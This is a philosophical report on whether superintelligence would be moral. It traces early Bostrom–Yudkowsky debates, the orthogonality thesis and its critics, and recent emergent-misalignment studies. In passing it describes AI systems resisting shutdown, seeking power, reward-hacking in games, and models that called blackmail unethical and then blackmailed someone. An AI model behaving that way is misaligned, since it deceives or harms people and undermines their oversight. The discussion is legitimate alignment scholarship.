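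This plan needs none of the five premises. The machine is supposed to use its intelligence to discover what its makers mean, which is a fact about the makers, so the plan does not require the moral facts that realists believe in. The desire supplies the motivation and its strength, and the makers choose a moral system that is good for human beings. The plan works only if engineers can install such a desire, and Bostrom's message does not explain how they would.

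When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people chose the wrong system, Bostrom conceded that they might be doomed. But he thought good safeguards would make this less likely, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Some weeks later, on 28 February 1999, he suggested giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret all its values as its creators had intended. This is a reasonable answer to the example of endless boredom, because nobody who asks an AI to keep people alive means that they should be bored forever.

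Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether to favour humans. Yudkowsky thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to people, and compared it to torturing children to death. Bostrom replied that he would do it even if it were slightly immoral, because people want to survive and should not make martyrs of themselves. He added that the universe had enough resources for a few inefficient humans, and that sparing them would be moral insurance in case human life turned out to have great value.

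Neither of them relied on the content premise. Bostrom wanted human survival built in "whether it's moral or not", in case morality did not require it. Yudkowsky was prepared to accept a morality that had no place for people. On 11 January 1999 he wrote that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with the superintelligences, though he did not expect them to reward him for it. In March he put the chance that they would treat people well at "a fifty-fifty coinflip", in a passage that Billy Brown, another list member, quoted. He still wanted superintelligence to be built, because he thought nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity otherwise. He was therefore much more confident that a superintelligence would be good than that it would treat people well.

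### Whether installed values would last

On 7 December Yudkowsky agreed with Brown that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a complex, self-modifying machine. Bostrom did not want to constrain the machine against its will. He wrote on 8 December that a society needs no police if nobody in it wants to commit crimes.

The argument continued in early 1999 in a thread on "posthuman mind control". Bostrom distinguished emotions from goals by describing a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still wants to defeat the enemy. He said an intelligent agent can do without emotions but has to know what it is trying to achieve. He called an agent's ultimate goals its fundamental values. In a message of 1 March, he argued that nobody deliberately changes these, except in one unusual case. He reasoned that people can rationally revise a value only by judging it against a more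 fundamental one, which is impossible for their most fundamental values.

Yudkowsky objected that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. He added that if Bostrom replied that a convert's old values had never been fundamental, the same might be true of an AI's goal of making people happy. On 4 March Bostrom discussed a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic. He wrote that believing in the healing power of crystals is a mistaken factual opinion, and that giving up this belief when the evidence is against it is rational but is not a change of values.

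Bostrom seems right about the crystals. Many religious conversions also begin with a change of factual belief, for example about whether a miracle happened. But some converts seem to end up wanting different things as ends in themselves, and Bostrom had allowed that this can happen, though not by rational choice. An engineer who wants an AI's values to last has to worry about such changes too.

### Billy Brown's "unified will"

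On 9 December, Brown told the list that nobody could predict how several hundred thousand lines of self-modifying code would behave. Brown argued that a fixed morality module would eventually break and that one that could adapt would mutate. The best people could do, in Brown's view, was teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope it arrived at a morality that required it to be nice to other thinking beings.

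The economist Robin Hanson replied that people could do slightly more. He suggested creating many AIs in contained environments and repeatedly selecting those that treated one another well. Once released, however, the AIs would face evolutionary pressures again, so he thought people could count on them to keep behaving well only if the wider world rewarded it.

On 10 December Brown made a more original argument about the strength premise, which was that an AI would never struggle to do the right thing. Humans have instincts, desires and a conscious moral system, which often conflict. An AI would have a single goal system that gave a single answer, so it would have nothing to struggle against. Hanson asked how he could possibly know this, since AI researchers had written many programs with conflicting goal systems and an executive module to settle the conflicts.

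The next day Brown restated the idea as a design recommendation. An AI can have any number of mechanisms for *suggesting* goals, but a single mechanism should select among them and enforce any limits on how the AI pursues them. Brown called the result "unified will". Such an AI might face dilemmas or lack information, but it would never knowingly violate its own ethics.

If engineers built it well, this machine would do what Socrates thought everyone does, and could not give in to a desire it condemned, as Leontius did. But a unified will guarantees only that the AI follows whatever rules its selecting mechanism uses. The machine that wants to clear the inhabited valley could have a unified will. It would score every plan by the electricity it produced and always choose the highest-scoring one. It might know that killing the villagers is wrong, but this knowledge would have no effect unless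 the selecting mechanism used it. Brown's design therefore supports the strength premise only for an AI whose selecting mechanism already uses the right rules.

### Morality as whatever superintelligences choose

In January 1999 members of the list were asking whether "objective morality" meant anything. One said he knew of no definition that avoided circularity. On 12 January Yudkowsky proposed defining it as "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence). He expected that superintelligences would all make the same choice, or at least all reject certain choices as objectively wrong. A day earlier he had described objective morality as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "motivates superintelligences".

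If these are definitions, they make the argument from intelligence to goodness much easier. A superintelligence is certain to act morally because it does what superintelligences choose to do, and the motivation and strength premises need no further defence. But the conclusion then has little content. If every superintelligence would clear the valley, clearing the valley would be moral by definition. Leibniz made the same objection to defining "good" as what God wills. The definition is also a problem for moral realism, because it seems to make moral truths depend on what some minds choose.

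Yudkowsky may have meant that the choices of superintelligences would be *evidence* of a morality that existed independently. This fits his comparison with physics better. If many minds with different origins investigated the same question and agreed, a common truth could explain their agreement, but so could other things. A hundred machines with different goals might all protect their power supplies just because each needed electricity.

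He added that he did not necessarily *believe* in objective morality and only thought it best to act as if it existed.

### Dan Fabulich and value relative to the agent

On 6 December Dan Fabulich, writing from Yale, had asked why a superintelligence would take any interest in objective morality. He argued that a mind cannot rationally step outside all its own rules, because any rule for breaking rules is one more rule. However clever a superintelligence was, it would judge moral questions from its own starting point. It might follow its own interests, by which he meant whatever it judged best. In this sense, he thought, even Mother Teresa was following her own interests.

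On 24 March 1999 Fabulich disputed the step in Yudkowsky's argument where the possibility that nothing matters cancels out. Yudkowsky had considered only two possibilities, that some goals have objective value and that no goals have any. Fabulich added a third, that goals have value *to a particular agent*. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, this might be good for the AI and bad for Fabulich, and both would be correct in their judgments.

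The third possibility does not cancel out. Suppose Fabulich gives a 50% chance to nothing mattering, 40% to objective value and 10% to value relative to the agent. Suppose also that helping to build the AI is worth 0 in the first case, 10 in the second and −50 to Fabulich in the third, because the AI dismantles him. The expected value of helping is 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, compared with 0 for not helping. He should refuse, even though he thinks objective value is four times as likely as value relative to the agent.

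Alejandro Dubrovsky had raised a similar problem in December. He pointed out that if moral answers differed between observers, a person could still be wrong about the answer that applied to him. Yudkowsky agreed and said that "opinion-independent" might be a better term than "observer-independent". But he knew of no observer-dependent theory plausible enough to count heavily against his plans.

In a shorter reply to Fabulich, Yudkowsky said he had since separated the AI's goal system from the idea of objective morality. The AI would only assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. The design then no longer depends on moral realism, but it also loses the reason for expecting the AI to be good. The option that is most correct to the AI might be to use Fabulich for parts, which is what he had been worried about.

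### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The change began as a small addition to the plan. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a 2008 post about his earlier views, Yudkowsky recalls thinking in 2000 that Brian Atkins, who was funding his work, would probably prefer not to die even if life turned out to be meaningless. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret helping him, so he began to consider what values an AI should fall back on if it found no objective morality. By 14 September 2000 he was telling the list that programmers could give an AI default goals for that case, which he had not believed two years earlier.

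According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky still regarded these goals as a contingency plan in 2001. He thinks having a backup made it easier to question his original view, because he could give it up without abandoning the whole project. But it also let him concede a little at a time, which he now considers a mistake because he kept repairing his old strategy when he should have rethought it.

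*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes what finally persuaded Yudkowsky. He came to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards a narrow range of outcomes, and saw that it could be made to steer towards any set of preferences. He thought his old design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, roughly by turning everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

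In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky also rejects the reasoning about zero value. It works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, instead of zero, when life is meaningless. In the earlier example, the investigation would then have an expected value of 99.1 and idleness 99, and the difference would still be 0.1. Any possibility in which all options are equally valuable cancels out, so there is nothing special about the possibility that life is meaningless. He had been treating value as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain.

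In the same post, he recalls how he had dealt with the is-ought gap. If an "ought" can come only from another "ought", he had argued, then by the same logic a cause can come only from another cause, and one could prove that nothing exists. Since things do exist, he suspected that both arguments were flawed in a way only a superintelligence could understand. He now says this was an attempt to plan around a question that confused him.

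Yudkowsky thinks his most important error was to assume that "should" names something that makes any mind act once that mind has derived it. He had assumed, in effect, that an argument which compelled every possible mind would be an argument about what is *right*. But if some argument made every mind that understood it paint things blue, we would learn something remarkable about minds and still have no reason to think that painting things blue is a duty. He later went further and denied the motivation premise. Caplan (2016) quotes a list in which Yudkowsky puts "moral internalism is false" next to the claim that AIs are not automatically nice.

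*Could Anything Be Right?* contains the retraction most relevant to the blank slate. In it, Yudkowsky calls his old superintelligence a "ghost of perfect emptiness". He had thought that such a mind, when it found that it knew nothing about morality, would at least see that it ought to think about the subject. But thinking means carrying out some particular procedure, and a mind with no information about morality has no reason to expect any procedure to answer moral questions better than a Ouija board would. It also has no reason to prefer one way of choosing procedures to another, and so on without end. Leaving the problem to a smarter successor does not help, because the first machine would have to know what kind of successor to build. Fabulich had made a similar point in 1998, saying that nobody can step outside all their rules at once.

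The argument counts against the knowledge premise even if there are moral facts. A mind could be extremely intelligent and never learn those facts because it never looked for them. Yudkowsky now thinks that people have to start from what their own minds would recognise as a moral argument, including the judgement that joy is better than sorrow, other things being equal. They can criticise and replace these starting points later, as scientists have refined their idea of evidence, but they always need some. An AI with different starting points might be answering a different question when it decides what to do.

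One reader objected in a comment on the post that evolved intuitions are as arbitrary as a stone tablet that says "Thou shalt murder", because people merely find the instructions in both. The objection is serious if Yudkowsky is claiming that human intuitions reveal what is really right. But a mind that rejected both the intuitions and the tablet as arbitrary would still need some way to decide what to consult instead.

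## The orthogonality thesis restated to hold even if there are moral facts

In 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a mind might recognise the good without being moved by it. In 2012 Bostrom published a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, nearly every point on it describes a possible agent.

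He uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality. His examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks a machine with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with anything like human values. The paperclip maximiser became the stock example, and the machine that would clear an inhabited valley for a solar farm is the same kind of agent.

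The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system could not have a very complicated goal, because it would need memory to store the goal and processing power to use it. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choice, or that nobody could predict what it would do. If its designers were competent, for example, one could predict a lot about its behavior from what they wanted.

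### If Hume was wrong about motivation

If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, the thesis is easier to defend, because a machine could learn every moral truth and still need a separate desire to act on it. But Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view, and describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

1. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
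2. The agent might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that motivate.
3. The agent might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, though its builders could still make it pursue any goal.

The first possibility contradicts the strength premise, and most internalists already accept that other motives can defeat moral ones. The second contradicts the knowledge premise. To predict what people do, a machine surrounded by them would only need to know what they *believe* is wrong, and it could know this without learning that cruelty is wrong. Similarly, a spy can learn which insults start fights in a foreign country without finding any of them insulting. The third possibility is the hardest to assess because it is difficult to say what such a mind would be like.

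Some philosophers think that certain desires are irrational in themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains like anyone else, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more and that it will happen to him, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

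Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be intelligent and plan his painful Tuesdays with great skill. He would be planning very badly if his goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, but it isn't, and instrumental rationality is only a matter of how well an agent pursues the goals it has.

Bostrom then applies this distinction to morality. He says the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. His reason is that an agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires.

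This reply lets a realist keep both the moral facts and their power to motivate. To refute the thesis, she would have to show that no mind can become extremely good at prediction and planning without also coming to understand morality. But Bostrom only raises the possibility of a mind that has these abilities without understanding morality, and does not show that one could exist.

### An example with two machines

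Decision theory offers a simple model of the separation between intelligence and goals. As Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain, AI researchers have traditionally regarded a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

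EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose a river is about to flood a village, and there is time to open one of two gates. Two machines, Guard and Wrecker, agree that the village has a 90% chance of surviving if the north gate opens and a 20% chance if the south gate opens. Guard assigns the village's survival a utility of 1, Wrecker assigns it −1, and both assign its destruction 0. The machines then read a survey showing that their map had labelled the gates the wrong way round, so they swap the two probabilities.

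| | North gate | South gate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, before the survey | 0.9 | 0.2 | North |
| Wrecker, before the survey | −0.9 | −0.2 | South |
| Guard, after the survey | 0.2 | 0.9 | South |
| Wrecker, after the survey | −0.2 | −0.9 | North |

The survey changes both machines' choices but does not bring them any closer together. Wrecker's utilities are Guard's with the sign reversed, so its expected utilities are too, whatever the probabilities. The act that Guard ranks first, Wrecker ranks last. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, tells an agent how to revise its probabilities and does not mention utilities:

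P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Suppose Wrecker becomes 99% sure that trying to drown the village is wrong. This makes no difference unless its utilities already depend on whether it does wrong. If it also subtracts 0.5 for acting wrongly, opening the north gate has an expected utility of −0.2 − (0.99 × 0.5) = −0.695, which is still higher than −0.9. Wrecker would spare the village only if its aversion to wrongdoing were strong enough to make the penalty greater than about 0.71.

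The model does not prove that real minds work this way. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who points out that the formal theory allows an agent to update its utilities without changing its probabilities. Decision theorists usually treat learning as a change in probabilities, but someone who thinks that moral discoveries change what a mind wants can fairly object that the model leaves out that possibility.

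### What people could build

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the thesis without taking a position on moral realism. He says that philosophers cannot settle that dispute empirically, whereas it is mainly an empirical question which motivations people could give a machine. He accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally, because of goals such as wanting to be less efficient. He instead defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

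One of Armstrong's arguments uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that is extremely good at earning whatever reward it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking a similar super-agent to design a machine that could exist and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who says that no efficient machine can have goal G must say that the super-agent would fail, and that humans would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy them all unless they produced a design.

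Armstrong next considers machines about as intelligent as people. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists have had very different goals, so if we can build such machines, we could probably give them an equally wide range of goals. He extends the range by pointing out that many people would do almost anything with a gun to their head, and that the gun does not make them less intelligent. Engineers could build a similar threat into a single machine, with one part that plans and aims to survive and another that threatens to erase it unless it makes progress towards G.

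Every superintelligence might still end up with one of a few goals, whatever its designers wanted. Armstrong calls this "convergence". He finds it implausible because it would have to happen even when the designers expected it and did all they could to prevent it. He also remarks that it sounds more believable when described as "rational beings" sharing a morality than as "superefficient algorithms" all doing the same task.

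One of his arguments concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect an oracle to an ordinary AI whose goal is to generate electricity. The AI uses the oracle to predict how much electricity each plan would produce, then picks the one that would produce the most. Together, the two machines form a superintelligent system with the same goal. So if a superintelligence must be moral, such an oracle must be impossible.

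A determined realist could accept this and say that an oracle clever enough to foresee the deaths in the valley would also see that it ought not to help, and would refuse to answer. The argument will not persuade her if she is sure that moral knowledge motivates any mind that has it. But she then has to believe that no machine could become superhumanly good at forecasting without acquiring something like a conscience. That is much harder to believe than the claim that some moral claims are true.

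Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines people could build. For AI designers, he treats it mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

### Whether the case for AI risk uses two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon agree that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. They object to the way other writers use this claim to argue that AI threatens humanity's existence:

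1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think the first premise requires *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to let the child win, or stop playing to deal with something more important. If "intelligence" means one thing in the first premise and another in the second, the conclusion does not follow.

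Müller and Cannon's main example is a machine that wants only to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this far beyond the game could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to say that it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

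Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider all these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the Go machine will correctly reject the claim that killing all humans, other things being equal, has negative utility.

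Häggström also explains why reflecting on a goal might not change it, much as Bostrom argued in 1999. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it can only judge by which goal leads to more paperclips, and that will nearly always be the goal it already has.

He allows exceptions. Suppose a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser will then change its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

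This seems a good answer to the charge that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. An agent can think broadly about *means* and never question its end. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders and general intelligence to a general who decides which battles are worth fighting. But even their general could be brilliant at deciding when to give up a battle to win the war and never ask whether the war is just.

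Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation. They say that this is a further assumption that needs its own defence, and that anyone who makes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They are right that it needs a defence. But the assumption does not replace the thesis, because a machine that understands morality and still pursues paperclips is an example of what the thesis allows.

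Dung agrees with Häggström that a superintelligence could reconsider its final goal but might have no motive to change it. He then considers the objection that human beings often change theirs. He replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is doubtful, since some hunger strikers starve themselves to death for a cause. He also replies that something independent of reasoning may determine an AI system's goals, even if this is not true of people. That reply is stronger, but whether it holds depends on how engineers make AI systems.

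### Häggström's "Tall Order"

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have had paperclips as its *final* goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind.

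Häggström thinks the assumption would be false if three claims were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it would compel such an agent to obey it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He calls the last claim internalism, but it is much stronger than motivational internalism because it covers the strength premise as well as the motivation premise.

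Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but does not rule it out. He concludes that the possibility that it is true lowers the risk from AI without removing it. For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is true should put the overall risk at 8%.

The risk may be above zero even if the Tall Order is true, because zero risk depends on the content premise. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a compromise in case morality requires as much pleasure as possible, whatever happens to human beings. People would keep the Milky Way, and the machine could have nearly everything else. But if the Tall Order were true, people could not make a superintelligence accept this compromise unless morality happened to allow it.

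Dung responds to an earlier version of Häggström's argument. He grants strong internalism for the sake of argument, but says it is a claim about when someone counts as making a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements cause. If a superintelligence turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists could deny that it had ever really judged killing wrong, just as they could with the amoralist, but Dung finds this "not comforting".

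This answers the argument if internalism is only a claim about concepts. It does not answer the Tall Order, in which moral knowledge compels the machine to act, or McDowell, who thinks that seeing a situation clearly can be enough to move a person. To answer these views, Dung needs his more general point that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that certain final goals are a *precondition* for having or learning certain abilities. In his view, the argument from internalism just assumes that having certain abilities causes certain goals.

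*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also argues that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them, and deserve praise or blame only because they can. If so, a machine could be a genuine moral agent, know the moral laws and still break them.

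### Whether a general reasoner would see what is worth pursuing

Some critics on internet forums make a more modest claim, that intelligence makes goodness likely. The post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral facts, these agents will tend to have true moral beliefs. It adds that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it, and concludes that superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

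A single example of a brilliant villain does not refute an argument about tendencies. But as a commenter on the post points out, several weak tendencies do not together make an outcome likely. A machine might also become able to overpower humanity long before it was intelligent enough for these tendencies to matter much. According to a footnote in the post itself, other motives could outweigh the moral one on one version of its step about motivation.

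Forum writers also compare ethics with mathematics. They argue that a machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and they see no reason why its general ability to reason would fail in ethics. They think it would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as it would see that pain on a Tuesday matters as much as any other pain.

The comparison gives the realist only limited support. A machine that gets its calculus wrong will build bad factories and make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to correct the mistake, but being wrong about ethics need not reduce its output. False moral views can also be consistent, so a mind that removed every contradiction from its beliefs might still not reach the truth. Realists can answer that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths directly, but they would then need to explain why any mind good at planning must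 have this ability.

One can support morally reflective machines without believing that intelligence makes them good. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, because they could become wiser and more virtuous than we are. But the proposal is conditional on first having strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming, tests of their philosophical ability, and a good record on less important decisions. The essay also proposes a compromise much like Bostrom's, in which current human values would govern the nearby part of space.

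### Railton on learning ethics and everything else

Railton, whose externalist account of moral facts appears earlier in this report, suggested in 2020 that moral and general learning may depend on each other. He hypothesized, in a passage Dung quotes, that a machine that developed high general intelligence might also become sensitive to what matters morally, and that engineers could not easily remove this sensitivity without damaging the machine's other abilities. His evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but research on what psychopaths understand about morality is too mixed to give the hypothesis much support.

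Dung points out that Railton's suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an intelligent and immoral machine could be possible even if the usual ways of building intelligent machines produced moral ones. But he accepts that the suggestion, if true, would weaken the case for worrying about AI. He replies that moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and still have no interest in doing what they recommend.

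This reply does not fully answer Railton, who writes about being "appropriately responsive" to ethically relevant features. Someone who notices that he is hurting a child and carries on is not responding appropriately, however well he can explain why it is wrong. Whether learning about the world produces the appropriate response along with the knowledge is an empirical question. If it does, distinguishing abilities from goals will not separate the two.

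*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a biological argument for a similar connection. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", meaning that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that animals' intelligence developed separately from their goals. But those goals need not benefit others, as when a wolf learns to catch deer. The argument also applies less clearly to machines, which need not have evolved to survive.

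### Whether the thesis is true by definition

If "intelligence" just means skill at achieving one's goals, whatever they are, it may seem obvious that intelligence can go with any goal. Armstrong acknowledges that a moral anti-realist might find the thesis too obvious to need defending. He also says it would be trivially true of a machine with a separately written utility function, since its programmers could replace that function without changing the rest. But people and neural networks have no such separate function.

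The definition alone shows only that a highly intelligent agent with a strange goal is not a contradiction. We could define a good driver as someone who reaches her destination quickly and safely. That definition does not mention eyesight, but it does not follow that a blind person could drive well. Similarly, a mind might need certain goals to become highly intelligent. Perhaps it would not learn enough about the world without curiosity, or enough about people without some interest in them.

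The thesis is close to a truism, then, if it is only about what is logically possible. Even this weak version refutes the claim that a superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of "intelligence", would *necessarily* be good. The stronger version, about what people could build, is substantive, and Armstrong gives it good support. We can't infer from either version how likely a machine is to have bad goals when engineers make it by the methods they actually use.

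A critic could instead define intelligence so that it includes moral insight and the will to act on it. Every superintelligence would then be good by definition, but we would have to ask whether AI companies were building machines that were intelligent in that sense.

### What goals training produces

Dung thinks current AI research gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, and training strengthens those that score higher on a formula called the reward function. Engineers can train a system to score well on nearly any reward function, including silly ones. For example, systems playing video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing properly.

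Dung leaves open whether engineers could also produce general ability in the real world using many different reward functions. If only a few would work, that would limit the goals a superintelligence could have. He also assumes, perhaps too simply, that the reward function determines a system's final goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that goals may "misgeneralize" to some degree, so that a system in a new environment pursues something its designers did not intend.

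The same paper is more encouraging about moral understanding. It follows Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini in arguing that language models consistently show a high degree of it, and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Such models resemble the superintelligence in Bostrom's 1998 proposal, which was supposed to work out what its makers meant. Their moral understanding is good evidence that training on human writing teaches a model what people consider right, but weaker evidence that the model will care, since some models have called blackmail unethical and then blackmailed someone.

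*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test based on decisions in science fiction, claims that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis. It argues that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But the systems built so far are a small and unusual sample of possible minds. They learned from human writing, and their developers usually trained them to behave well. They might show that this kind of training tends to produce decent behaviour, but they don't show that intelligence tends to produce it.

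*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more cautious point that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or "the objective moral good". It concludes only that, if most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power, then before releasing a system we should not be *extremely* confident that it will not seek power.

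### Emergent misalignment

Recent experiments show how easily a model's behaviour can change. When researchers train a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area, it starts to misbehave in others as well, an effect called "emergent misalignment". For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice might also give malicious answers to questions about politics.

Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why the bad behaviour spreads. They found that a model could learn to misbehave in the narrow area alone, but only if they penalised it for departing from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, it learned to misbehave more generally. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was harder to disrupt.

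Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, traced the effect in the Qwen2.5 family of models to a pattern of internal activity that works like a "persona". When they added this pattern to a model that shared only its early training with the original, 2.83% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random patterns. The increase was small, but removing the pattern from a misaligned model roughly halved the spread of bad behaviour in one of their tests.

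Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. They used a model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict how badly it would answer each question afterwards, so the misbehaviour depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the new examples.

These findings support Bostrom's thesis more than the view that intelligence produces goodness. The narrow training is tiny compared with the training that gave the model its knowledge, so there is little reason to think the model forgets what people consider wrong. Yet it behaves worse afterwards, so whatever moral understanding it had was not enough to keep its behaviour good.

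They also give some support to the idea that a model's traits are entangled. If training a model to do one bad thing makes it worse in other ways, its aims may not vary independently, and training it to be honest or kind might also have broader benefits than its developers intended. But this is a link between kinds of conduct, whereas Railton suggests one between good conduct and intelligence.

A suggestion that Häggström credits to Armstrong fits these results quite well. Suppose a machine's final goal moves through a space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, some good and some bad, and designers would have to start the machine close enough to a good one. Emergent misalignment looks more like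 this last possibility, though giving bad answers to test questions is not the same as having a bad final goal.

More capable models may not be safer from this effect. A forum post, *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, interprets the effect as a model inferring from its training examples which role to play. It suggests that larger models may distinguish good and bad roles more sharply, so switching them from one to the other would take less training. If that is right, a more intelligent model could be easier to corrupt.
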